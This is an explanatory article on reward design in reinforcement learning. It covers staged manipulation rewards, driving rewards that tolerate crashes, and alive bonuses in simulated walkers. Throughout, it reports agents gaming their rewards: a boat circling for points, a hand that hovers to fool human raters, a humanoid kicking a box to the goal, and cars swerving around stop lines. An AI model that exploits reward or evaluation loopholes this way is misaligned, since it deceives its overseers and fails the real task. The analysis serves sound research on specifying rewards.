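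In the boat race, the designer can let each target count only once. The boat can then score only three hits in the lagoon and has to follow the course to find more targets. It still gets no reward for crossing the finish line after the last target, so the designer has to add one. Giving the brick reward only once would have been a partial fix, because the agent could still collect it by flipping the brick. But the agent would no longer have collected more reward for every step the brick stayed upside down.

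One-time rewards also have two drawbacks. The reward depends on what happened earlier in the episode, so two states that look identical can have different rewards, which makes learning harder for an agent that can't observe that history. A robot that drops an object also gets no credit for picking it up again. Potential-based shaping avoids the second problem by subtracting credit for the drop and restoring it for the recovery.

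A larger final reward helps the agent that won't let go of the brick. In the example above, raising the stacking reward from 1 to 10 per step lowers the required success rate from 30% to 3%. It does little for an agent that flips bricks and has never made a stack, because that agent never receives the reward. For the boat, the bonus for finishing has to exceed everything it could earn by circling in the lagoon for the rest of the episode. If the loop earns 3 points every ten seconds, a bonus of 100 matches about five and a half minutes of circling. In a longer episode, circling earns more than finishing, and even in a shorter one the boat earns the most by delaying the finish, like the robot that waited beside its goal.

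OpenAI suggested avoiding the score by having the agent imitate human players or asking people to judge its races. But human judgement can fail in much the same way as the brick's height. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned from human ratings to hover between the camera and an object, where it appeared to be grasping the object.

### Staged rewards in 2025 and 2026

Manipulation researchers still reward intermediate stages, but some now give credit only for new progress. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) trained a simulated arm to lift a cube and then stack it on another. An earlier version of their hand-written lifting reward depended on the cube's current height. Like the boat, the agent collected reward without completing its task, in this case by hovering partway up and earning reward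 at every step.

They replaced that term with one that rewards only height above the highest point so far in the episode:

lifting reward = 500 × (new height gained, while the gripper touches the cube) + 5 on success

If heights are in metres, as in their stacking reward, a full lift of 10 cm earns 50 from the first term, ten times the success bonus. The agent can collect the 50 only once, and only by raising the cube, so completing the lift always adds to its return. If the term rewarded current height instead, the same ratio would encourage the agent to hover rather than finish the lift.

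Nouri and colleagues trained a separate policy for each stage:

| Stage | Partial credit | Reward for completing the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | A penalty equal to the distance from the cube | 1 |
| Grasp | New progress in distance and alignment, and 1 for alignment | 10 |
| Lift | New height, while touching the cube | 5 |
| Place | Change in a potential based on the distance to the target position | 10 |

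Their test for a grasp is much stricter than a height of 3 cm. Both finger pads must touch the cube, and the cube must have risen more than 5 mm, for two steps in a row and at least three steps after the gripper closed. The alignment reward is less carefully specified. Read literally, the formula gives a reward of 1 at every aligned step, so eleven such steps would outweigh a successful grasp. The code presumably gives this reward only once, since the trained grasping policies succeeded 94% of the time.

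The placing stage uses the potential-based form from the previous section, without the discount factor. For a cube 10 cm to the side, omitting the factor changes the reward by about 0.02 per step, which is negligible next to the final reward of 10. The potential is highest 5 cm above the final height until the cube is nearly over its target, so that the arm doesn't push it into the side of the other cube. Because a fixed script then opens the gripper and holding on earns no reward, this policy has no incentive to keep the cube.

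The full sequence stacked the cubes in 71.6% of 450 test episodes. Of the 128 failures, 63 came in the placing stage, and 46 of those ran out of time. On lifting alone, a single policy trained on a simpler reward succeeded more often than the chain of three policies (91.4% versus 85.8%), though it needed more training and one of its 15 runs failed completely.

Other recent rewards combine strict conditions with caps. *GOTT* (2026), on robot hands, rewards lifting only while the thumb and at least one other finger touch the object. The reward stops increasing at 5 cm so that throwing the object higher earns nothing extra. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) also caps the reward for height, and adds a term that increases with each stage the robot reaches.

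A condition can still be too loose at the last stage. In *HLO-AMP*, Sleiman, Hammoud and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk to a box, lift it, carry it and put it down, with the reward for each phase limited to 1 before weighting. Their controller completed 80.7% of simulated episodes. A single policy trained for comparison, without the low-level controller that had learned from human movement, succeeded in 3.6%. In those episodes it kicked the box along the ground to the goal, which counted as success because the test depended only on where the box ended up.

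Rewards learned from data can have the same problem. *RoboLongR* (2026) points out that a high progress estimate doesn't establish that the robot completed the earlier stages, and trains its reward model on stage order as well as progress.

Designers can also reduce the need for partial credit by changing where episodes start. Popov and colleagues started some agents at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack bricks. With a reward for stacking alone, every agent learned the task within a million steps. However, this method requires an existing controller or a human demonstrator. In *Dex-One2Many*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead generate the starting points in simulation. A vision-language model divides one human video into stages, and the simulator places the objects and the robot's hand in many arrangements that fit each stage. They also kept a dense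 reward for every stage. On a real robot hand, the resulting policies averaged a 75% success rate with object positions not shown in the video.

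## Driving rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

Knox and colleagues looked for flaws in published driving rewards by calculating the return each would give to a few imagined drives. Most of the rewards gave a higher return to a drive that ends in a crash than to a car that stays parked. This method required no training, whereas Popov and colleagues found the flaw in their stacking reward by watching what the arm did.

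Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode, so they wrote to the papers' authors for the missing details. The ten papers date from 2017 to 2020 and concern research systems, not cars on sale. The journal version of the survey appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

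### A crash halfway or a parked car

The simplest test compares two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays where someone last parked it. Nearly anyone would choose the second, so a sound reward should give it the higher return. Nine of the ten rewards allow the calculation (in the tenth task, collisions cannot happen), and seven of the nine give the crash the higher return. Six of the nine:

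| Task and year of the reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving with imitation (CIRL), 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Intersection with limited visibility, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
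| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive), 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Only the last two rank the parked car above the crash. The 2017 reward, from the paper that introduced CARLA, is an example of how the others go wrong. It gives 1 for every metre of progress, so driving half of a 1 km trip adds 500. Leaving the lane completely subtracts 2. Collision damage, which Knox and colleagues take to run from 0 to 1, has a weight of −0.00002, so a total wreck subtracts only as much as 0.02 mm of progress adds.

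The returns depend on assumptions about speed, route length and traffic. Knox and colleagues list these so that readers can change them, and expect that no change will alter the qualitative results, but one change reverses the result for the 2020 reward. Under that reward, a parked car is penalised 16.67 every second because it is 16.67 metres per second below its target speed, but the agent sets the target itself. If the agent lowered the target nearly to zero, parking would earn about 2,300, mostly from a term that rewards distance from other vehicles, and would beat even the successful trip. Another of the seven failures comes from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from road-safety standards. Excluding these two rewards, five of the remaining seven fail.

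The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Discounting would not fix the CARLA reward, because it shrinks the penalty at the end of the drive more than the reward for progress before it.

A successful trip earns the most under every reward in the table, so none of them trains a car to crash on purpose. The problem arises when the car can make progress only by taking a risk, such as pulling out into fast traffic. Waiting, like parking, earns little or nothing, so taking the risk can have a higher expected return even if it often ends in a crash.

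### How many successful trips offset a crash

A reward that passes this test may still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure the tolerance, Knox and colleagues look for the success rate at which driving and parking have the same expected return, which they call the indifference point. If *p* is the probability that a trip succeeds, then at this point

return for parking = *p* × return for success + (1 − *p*) × return for a crash

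The 2018 intersection reward subtracts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and gives 1 for reaching the other side. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Parking until the 20-second limit returns −1, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and a crossing in 4 seconds returns 0.8.
2. Compared with parking, a crash therefore loses 9.1 and a success gains 1.8.
3. Dividing 9.1 by 1.8 shows that about 5.06 successful crossings offset one crash, which makes *p* about 83%.
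4. A crossing is about 20 metres long, and the crash itself adds half a crossing. The car thus covers 5.56 × 20 metres, or about 110 metres, per collision.

Under this reward, a car that crashes once every 120 metres does better to drive than to stay parked.

LeTS-Drive has the strictest reward of the nine. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5), where *v* is the speed of impact, and Knox and colleagues assume the car's average speed of 1.35 metres per second. About 25 successful trips of 40 metres then offset one crash, which gives 1.02 km per collision. (Their appendix prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, which would fit a collision at zero speed. The published indifference point matches the −2,342 in the table.)

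For comparison with human drivers, Knox and colleagues used crash rates by age from the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* for US drivers in 2014 and 2015. They multiplied the rate for 16- to 17-year-olds by 37 to account for drunkenness. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- to 17-year-old. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, who by implication drives roughly 2,000 km per crash.

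The comparison is unfair in some ways. The human figures count only police-recorded crashes and average over all kinds of road, while the LeTS-Drive car moves at walking pace through crowded intersections and curves. Raising the impact speed to 10 metres per second, with everything else unchanged, also raises the tolerated distance between crashes to about 45 km. That is still far short of 2,000 km, and no reasonable driver would accept one crash for every five left turns.

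These figures describe the rewards and do not measure how often the trained cars crash. A trained car may crash much less often than its reward would allow, because a completed trip earns more than an interrupted one, or more often if training goes badly.

### The penalty that a human crash rate implies

The arithmetic is easier for a reward that consists only of progress and a collision penalty, with nothing for parking. Suppose the car earns *a* per kilometre and loses *P* per collision. If it drives *D* kilometres between collisions, it earns *aD* − *P* over that distance. This is above zero, the return for parking, whenever *D* is greater than *P*/*a*. The tolerated distance per collision is therefore

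*D* = *P*/*a*

With a reward of 100 per kilometre and a crash penalty of 100, one crash per kilometre is acceptable under the reward function. The longer calculation above gives the same answer here because the half trip before the crash cancels out.

Unlike the tolerated distance, the result of the crash-or-idle test can depend on the route length that the tester assumes. Under the same reward, a crash halfway through a 1 km trip returns 50 − 100 = −50, which is worse than parking. A crash halfway through a 3 km trip returns 150 − 100 = 50, which is better than parking.

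Designers can also run the formula backwards, from an acceptable crash rate to a penalty. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, cite two human rates, one for the whole United States and one for San Francisco. At 100 per kilometre:

| Standard | Distance per crash | Penalty required |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 km | 100 |
| Drunk 16 to 17 year old (estimate) | about 2,000 km | about 200,000 |
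| Drivers in San Francisco | 24,800 km | 2.48 million |
| US drivers, crashes reported to the police | 829,000 km | 82.9 million |

The last row is probably stricter than necessary. People choose to drive at the average US crash rate, so most trips are evidently worth more to them than the risk. Knox and colleagues suggest very rough bounds on the risk American society accepts, based on the law forbidding drunk driving but letting sober 16-year-olds drive. Their figures imply about 75,000 km per crash for the sober teenager, which would put the penalty between 200,000 and 7.5 million. Even the lower figure is thousands of times the reward for a 1 km trip.

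### Whether a large penalty stops the car from moving

A penalty of that size could trap a policy early in training in the conservative local optimum described in the first section, where the car learns not to move. Even at the lower figure, a car that crashes once per kilometre would lose 199,900 per kilometre. This gives designers a reason to penalise collisions less.

Knox and colleagues reply that the reward defines the task and should not depend on how well the car currently drives. They would set the true penalty at a level suited to real roads and gradually raise the training penalty to that level, as in the first section. Another option is to start training from a policy that already drives fairly well.

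They did not test either method on a penalty in the hundreds of thousands, and left that to future work. One practical difficulty is that the agent learns about crashes by having them. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier driving planners of this kind trained on 1 to 10 million samples. At ten samples a second and 30 km/h, 10 million samples cover about 8,300 km, a hundredth of the average distance between US crashes. A run of that length is too short to distinguish a driver who matches the average human from one who crashes ten times as often.

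### Shaping, tuning and the other checks

Knox and colleagues are confident that, besides keeping collision penalties low, the designers in 13 of the 19 surveyed publications used shaping to help their cars learn. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight or overtake, and one penalized having the turn signal on. It is often easy to think of a situation where such a term does harm. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

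Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated its shaping terms from the reward that defined the task or discussed a guarantee such as the potential-based form. Only two acknowledged that they used shaping. One of these, on the racing game, reported that the car did not take the best line through bends, partly because the reward kept the car in the middle of the track.

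All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or terms until it drove acceptably. This probably explains why the survey found no blatant loopholes like the circling bicycle, since a designer who watches the agent would notice and remove them. A crash penalty that is too small is harder to spot, because a car can drive well in the test scenarios even if its reward function would also give high scores to much worse driving.

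Knox and colleagues also worry that designers fit the weights to one algorithm and one length of training run, then use the reward elsewhere. Any comparison between algorithms would favour the one used to tune the reward. They accept trial and error for shaping terms, and for cases where watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what good driving is. When they wrote, they knew of no research on the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error; a later section covers the controlled evidence.

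Their eight checks ask whether a reward function has any of these problems:

1. Shaping without a guarantee that it is safe.
2. A ranking of two drives that people would reverse, as in the crash-or-idle test.
3. A tolerance for risk that people would reject, as shown by the indifference point.
4. A loophole that trained agents exploit.
5. A missing outcome, such as passenger comfort.
6. An outcome that two terms both count.
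7. Weights tuned by trial and error.
8. An incomplete description of the task, including the discount factor and the conditions that end an episode.

Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward. The last four are warnings that call for a closer look.

### Route completion as the main reward

Jaeger and colleagues, at the University of Tübingen, replaced the weighted sum in 2025. At each step, their reward is

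reward = percentage of the route completed in this step × penalty factors − *T*

Each penalty factor is 1 while the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and lower while the car breaks that rule. A major infraction such as a collision ends the episode. The final penalty *T* is 1 for collisions and red-light violations, and 0 otherwise. Because the factors multiply progress, a stationary car earns no reward, however well it is positioned.

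The reward for Roach, a CARLA planner, adds up terms for speed, position and orientation. It rewards a car for standing still at a red light, since zero is then the correct speed. Some agents trained with it learned to sit through the short green phase and wait for the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this, but the trained policies still slowed down when approaching a green light.

These tests used the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with every infraction. When Jaeger and colleagues increased the number of samples per training update from 256 to 1,024, the score under the Roach reward dropped from 34 to 2. On many routes, those agents barely drove and collected the rewards for position and orientation instead. Under the new reward, the score rose from 21 to 38, and with 300 million training samples it reached 64. A rule-based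 planner with inside information about the test scenarios scored 73.

Yet the new reward fails the crash-or-idle test, because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car earns 0. On a 1 km route, the formula *P*/*a* gives a tolerated distance of 10 metres per collision. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty *T* small so that a policy early in training does not lose reward by starting to drive. The main deterrent to crashing is losing the reward for the rest of the route. Ignoring discounting, that reward is worth about 100 at the start, 50 at the halfway point and almost nothing near the destination.

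The reward's preference for a crash over staying parked matters less in the benchmark than it would on a road. The benchmark requires the car to attempt every route, and its driving score also ranks a car that crashes with its route half finished above one that never moves. On a real road, a car can decline a trip or wait for a safer moment, but this reward gives it little reason to do either.

### Self-play with randomized weights

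Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept the weighted sum but did not fix one set of weights. Their system, Gigaflow, uses self-play, in which a single policy controls all the simulated road users. The reward has nine groups of terms, including goals reached, collisions, comfort, lane position and red lights. At the start of each episode, every agent receives its own random weights, which it can observe. The policy therefore learns a range of driving styles, from cautious to, in a few cases, willing to drive against traffic. After training, the designer can choose among these styles by changing the weights given to the policy.

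Training covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. With weights that prioritised safety, the cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers. The simulated cars had an easier task, because they shared the road only with other agents running the same policy on similarly cautious settings, and the test used less noise than training.

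Randomizing the weights did not remove the effects of discounting. At a long red light, an agent that discounts future rewards may gain more from running the light than from waiting, even if running it carries a substantial penalty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights in training to ten seconds. They also suspended a small penalty for elapsed time whenever a car was stationary, so that cars would lose less reward by waiting at intersections.

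Designers still have to choose the range for each weight. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives the ranges used in a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. A car earns 0.25 for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. A collision with another vehicle subtracts *C* × (1 + 0.1*v*), where *v* is speed in metres per second and *C* is a random weight between 0 and 1. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, waypoints earn about 3.6 per kilometre, and a collision at full speed subtracts at most 2.4. Even with *C* at its maximum, a car that has one such collision every 660 metres or so earns as much from waypoints as it loses from collisions.

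The trained cars did better than that. On three CARLA benchmarks, the stronger of the two policies had 15 collisions with other vehicles and one with a pedestrian. It completed at least 70 km of driving on one of those benchmarks alone, by a rough count, so it drove several kilometres per collision. A car usually loses little progress by avoiding another, so even a modest penalty can make avoidance worthwhile. The weights still had some effect. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions during the last part of training, though only about 19% of random pairs of cars would include such a car. Raising the weight for driving off the road beyond 0.25 made no further difference.

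Some of the remaining failures came from what the reward terms measured. The red-light penalty applied when a car crossed a stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so some cars avoided the penalty by swerving around the line into the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues attribute about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to this manoeuvre. Raising the penalty would only have increased the incentive to swerve. They propose an additional penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red.

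### Collision penalties in other recent rewards

Low collision penalties remain common. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and subtract 1 for a collision, so one successful trip offsets one crash. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these terms alone, two arrivals offset five collisions with vehicles, and three offset five collisions with people. The 2018 intersection reward was stricter, since it took five successes to offset one crash. However, these weights alone do not determine how the newer cars drive, because the first system also learns from human driving, and safe reinforcement learning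 usually limits risk through a separate constraint.

Some designs cancel the reward for progress made just before a crash. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) gives any 3.2-second stretch of driving that contains a collision a fixed return of −5, regardless of the car's progress during that stretch. Progress from earlier stretches still counts. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists another approach, a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

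Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained one policy on a reward that covered only collisions, driving off the road, and reaching the goal. The reward needed almost no tuning, but the policy adapted too closely to the traffic it had trained with. In difficult scenarios, the policy scored 59.5 out of 100 among cars driven by the same kind of policy and 46.7 among cars that followed a standard rule-based model.

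Their benchmark calculates that score by multiplication. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, and only successful drives earn points for comfort and lane position. A car that crashes halfway therefore gets no credit for the first half of the trip. But a parked car also scores zero, so any chance of success makes driving the better choice. To rank a parked car above one that causes a crash, someone would have to choose a negative score for the crash.

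## Alive bonuses and energy penalties in walking and running robots

Rewards for walking usually include an alive bonus and a control cost. A robot that stands still avoids accidents, collects the alive bonus as easily as one that walks, and keeps its control cost low. If the penalties outweigh everything else in the reward, the robot may do better by falling over at once, because a fall usually ends the episode and the penalties with it.

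### Three standard walking rewards

Gymnasium is a software library of simulated tasks on which researchers compare learning algorithms. Its walking and running robots appeared in 2016, and Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, a release announcement from the library's maintainers, estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them. It also calls the robot models, which date from about 2012, unrealistic. The documentation pages Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* and Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* give the default rewards:

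Hopper: reward = 1 + speed − 0.001 × squared action

HalfCheetah: reward = speed − 0.1 × squared action

Humanoid: reward = 5 + 1.25 × speed − 0.1 × squared action − 0.0000005 × squared contact force

Speed is the forward velocity in metres per second, and the squared action is the sum of the squared motor commands. The constants 1 and 5 are alive bonuses.

| Robot | Largest possible control cost per step | Length of a full episode (1,000 steps) | What ends the episode early |
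|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.003 | 8 seconds | Torso below 0.7 m or tilted by more than about 11° |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, moves only in a vertical plane) | 0.6 | 50 seconds | Nothing |
| Humanoid | 0.27 | 15 seconds | Torso below 1 m or above 2 m |

At full effort, the cheetah's control penalty equals the reward it earns for 0.6 metres per second of speed. The hopper's control penalty is almost zero.

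### When standing still earns more than running

Let *b* be the alive bonus, *w* the weight on speed and *v* the running speed, and ignore the control cost. A standing robot earns *b* at every step to the end of the episode. A running robot earns *b* + *wv* per step until it falls. The two earn the same if the runner stays up for this fraction of the episode:

*b* / (*b* + *wv*)

| Running speed | Hopper | Humanoid |
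|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 50% | 80% |
| 2 m/s | 33% | 67% |
| 4 m/s | 20% | 50% |

A humanoid running at 2 metres per second therefore has to stay upright for 10 of its 15 seconds to match one that stands still. Discounting shortens this time sharply because it reduces the value of the future bonuses lost in a fall. With a discount factor of 0.99, the humanoid has to run for only 110 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, and the hopper for 41 steps, or a third of a second.

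If a standing robot and a running robot never fall, both collect the same alive bonus, and the running robot earns more total reward however large the bonus is. The size of the bonus affects the choice between standing and running only through the risk of falling. That risk is high early in training, and a robot can learn to stand much sooner than to run.

### When falling early earns more than staying up

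Suppose an untrained robot's net reward is −0.3 per step because the penalties for its jerky movements exceed the reward for its progress. Its total is −300 if it stays up for 1,000 steps, but only −6 if a fall ends the episode after 20, so a penalty for falling would have to exceed 294 to make staying up the better choice.

With a discount factor γ, a robot that stays up loses about 0.3/(1 − γ) in expectation from any point onwards. At γ = 0.99 that is 30, so any fall penalty above 30 makes falling worse than staying up. An alive bonus of more than 0.3 per step also works, since each further step then adds to the return. The Gymnasium humanoid's bonus of 5 is about 18 times its largest control cost, which leaves a wide margin but also makes standing still attractive.

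Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, repeats a colleague's story of an agent learning to navigate a room. Leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty. The agent often received negative rewards and rarely positive ones, so it learned to leave quickly. Leaving presumably earned more than the poor navigation the agent could manage, but less than good navigation would have. Irpan had not seen a video of the behaviour.

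### Documented cases of standing, falling and running upside down

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained the Gymnasium robots by changing a policy's parameters in random directions, running an episode with each change, and moving towards the changes that scored better. Under the default rewards, this search produced robots that stood still for 1,000 steps. A humanoid earns 5,000 for standing still that long, minus a small control penalty. Their best humanoid policies averaged more than 11,500, so running clearly earned more and the search had got stuck on a lower-scoring behaviour.

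Mania and colleagues fixed the problem by subtracting the alive bonus during training and restoring it for the final scores. With the bonus, a humanoid that runs at 2 metres per second for one second and then falls earns about 500, a tenth of what it would earn by standing. Without it, the same run earns about 170 and standing earns nothing, so a short, clumsy run can count as an improvement during the search. The researchers suspect that the bonus was included to help policies that choose actions partly at random, since these move constantly and can't settle into standing still.

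The bonus also distorted how researchers measured success. Some had counted the humanoid task as learned once a policy reached a return of 2,500, which a robot can earn by standing still for half an episode. Others set the threshold at 5,280, only slightly above the return for standing still for the whole episode. Mania and colleagues set it at 6,000.

In training runs from 100 random starting points, some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. The reward for speed depends only on how fast the body's centre of mass moves in the required direction, so a humanoid that travels the right way while facing the wrong way loses none of this reward. These gaits appeared in the runs that learned more slowly, which suggests that the reward gave them no advantage, but it also had no term against them.

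Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a simulated two-legged walker with alive bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, ten times each, and tested every policy without the bonus. The walkers trained with the default bonus of 1 did far better than the others. Those trained with no bonus fell forward, which earns a little reward for speed, and those trained with a bonus of 5 balanced but never took a step.

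Reda and colleagues describe both failures as local minima, where better behaviour existed but small changes to the policy did not lead to it. The arithmetic above supports this for the bonus of 5, since a robot that walks without falling collects the same bonus as one that stands still, plus the reward for progress. But a policy that still falls often may earn less than one that stands still, so "stuck" here means that the robot never got past the stage when walking was risky.

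Changing what the policy controlled, while keeping the reward the same, gave more evidence that learning can get stuck. The policy chose target joint angles instead of motor torques, and a simple controller moved the joints towards those angles. Standing then required only one constant set of angles, and more robots settled into standing, especially the two-legged walker. Starting the walker's training from a wider range of poses helped it escape this behavior.

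Irpan describes a video of a simulated cheetah that learned to run on its back. Its reward included no alive bonus. Irpan guesses that the untrained cheetah first found that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, and then that a single strong push, which flipped it over, earned slightly more. From there, learning to slide along on its back would have been easier than learning to get up and run.

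Irpan classes this as stuck learning and considers such cases much more common than reward hacking. However, the post gives no returns for upright and upside-down running, so the diagnosis rests on Irpan's judgement. The HalfCheetah reward has no term for posture, and the episode continues even if the robot flips over. If upside-down running were just as fast, it would earn the same reward.

### Reward weights for a real humanoid

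Rewards for real robots need more terms, because a real robot can overheat, break a joint or slip on a floor that the simulator modelled badly. Sleiman and colleagues, whose box-carrying humanoid appeared in an earlier section, list 11 weights for the policy that directs the robot through the task. Eight of them are:

| What the term measures | Weight | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in the current phase of the task (at most 1) | 10 | Neglecting the task |
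| A constant for every step (the alive bonus) | 5 | Ending the episode early |
| Commands outside the range of the human demonstrations | −10 | Movements that the low-level controller never practised |
| Squared change in the command | −0.1 | Jerky motion |
| Squared joint torques | −0.0005 | Excessive motor effort |
| Closeness to a joint's limit | −10 | Driving joints into their stops |
| Contact forces above 6,000 newtons | −10 | Violent impacts |
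| Sideways speed of a foot on the ground | −0.5 | Slipping |

While the robot walks to the box, half of the progress reward is for moving towards it and half is for facing it. A robot that stands still and faces the box earns 10 of a possible 15 per step before penalties, 5 for progress and 5 for staying alive. This ratio is the same as for the Gymnasium humanoid at 2 metres per second, so 110 steps of walking again make up for a fall when the discount factor is 0.99.

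Two other choices make waiting less attractive. Once the box is in place, the robot earns the full 15 per step for standing still with empty hands, so it gains by finishing early. Sleiman and colleagues also end the episode if picking up the box takes too long. As long as the rewards per step are positive, ending the episode penalizes the robot, because it loses the rewards it would have collected later.

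### Why the printed weights cannot be compared

The torque weight in the table is 20,000 times smaller than the weight on contact forces, but torque can still dominate the reward. With this weight, the dozen joints in the first section's example, at 30 newton metres each, would incur a penalty of 5.4 per step, which is more than the alive bonus.

On a heavier robot, 12 joints might each exert 90 newton metres. Their squares add up to 97,200, so even a weight of 0.00001 produces a penalty of 0.97, about the same as the penalty for one unwanted contact with a weight of 1. Measuring torque in a different unit would change the sum but not the robot's behaviour, provided the designer converted the weight to match.

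The same weight can also be negligible. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) gives joint torque a weight of 0.00001 in the reward for a four-legged robot with an arm. The weight multiplies an exponential function that falls from 1 at zero torque towards 0 as torque grows, so the term can never contribute more than 0.00001 per step, while each unwanted contact subtracts 1.

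The limit on a term matters as much as its weight. The formula for the Gymnasium humanoid caps the squared contact force at 10 before multiplying it by the weight, so the penalty could never exceed 0.000005. The list of settings on the same page instead caps the weighted penalty, which could then reach 10, twice the alive bonus. A bug kept this penalty at zero for everyone who trained on version 4 of the task.

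Weights don't carry over well between robots either. The Farama Foundation's instructions for loading two commercial four-legged robots into the same task use a control-cost weight 50 times higher for one (0.05) than for the other (0.001).

It is more useful to compare the terms by multiplying each weight by how much its term changes between wanted and unwanted behaviour. The alive bonus may be the largest number in the reward at every step, but it doesn't affect the choice between two gaits that never fall. Gymnasium reports each term separately, so users can make this comparison, although some earlier versions reported the control cost unweighted.

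### Phasing penalties in

Raising the penalties gradually, as described earlier for cars that learn not to move, also helps against early falling. With the torque penalty of 5.4 above and an alive bonus of 5, a robot that makes no progress loses 0.4 per step, so it gets a higher total reward by falling early. If the designer starts by multiplying the penalty by 0.1, the same robot earns about 4.5 per step and does better by staying up. The factor then rises to 1 during training. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) used such a schedule in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and Seo and colleagues' humanoids learned in a similar way.

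The penalty schedule has to match the speed of learning. If the penalties rise faster than the robot improves, the total reward per step turns negative, and the robot again scores higher by falling and ending the episode early. If they rise too late, the robot may already have settled on a wasteful gait that small changes can't fix. Returns from early and late in training also become hard to compare, because the same behaviour scores lower as the penalties grow.

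A designer can get a similar effect by changing the simulated motors instead of the reward. Reda and colleagues describe earlier experiments that scaled the motors' torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Stronger motors led to higher returns, and below a certain strength the robot failed to learn to walk at all. But strong motors allow unnatural movement, so Reda and colleagues suggest starting with high limits and lowering them during training.

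### Clipping negative totals at zero

The open-source training code legged_gym, from ETH Zurich, has a setting that changes a step's reward to zero whenever its terms add up to a negative number. With this setting, a robot can never gain by falling early, because no step it takes while upright can lower its total reward.

Clipping also weakens large penalties. Suppose a robot earns 1 for progress in a step and incurs a penalty of 10 for a collision. Without clipping, the collision lowers that step's reward from 1 to −9. With clipping, it lowers the reward only from 1 to 0, a tenth of the reduction the designer intended. The reward would still fall only to 0 if the designer raised the penalty to 100.

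Clipping negative totals to zero may also leave an untrained robot with zero reward at nearly every step. Totals of −0.1 and −5 both become zero, so the robot learns nothing from reducing its penalties until the total is positive. Phasing the penalties in reduces this problem, and designers can combine it with clipping. In legged_gym, the code adds a separate penalty for falling after clipping the total, so that penalty is not clipped.

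### Adapting the weights during training

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, replace fixed penalty weights with limits. The designer sets the largest acceptable value of each penalty, such as a tilt of 0.2 radians (about 11°), and their method, ROGER, recalculates the weights at every step.

For each penalty, the program divides a cautious estimate of its current size by its limit and squares the result. It adds up these squares and caps the sum at 1. The sum becomes the total weight on the penalties, shared out in proportion to the squares, and the weight on the main reward is whatever remains:

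| Sideways tilt | Forward tilt | Weight on speed | Weight on sideways tilt | Weight on forward tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the limit | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half the limit | Half the limit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| At the limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A robot at its limit therefore gets no reward for speed and can improve its score only by straightening up. The estimate allows for three standard deviations of variation between runs, so the weights shift before the robot reaches the limit.

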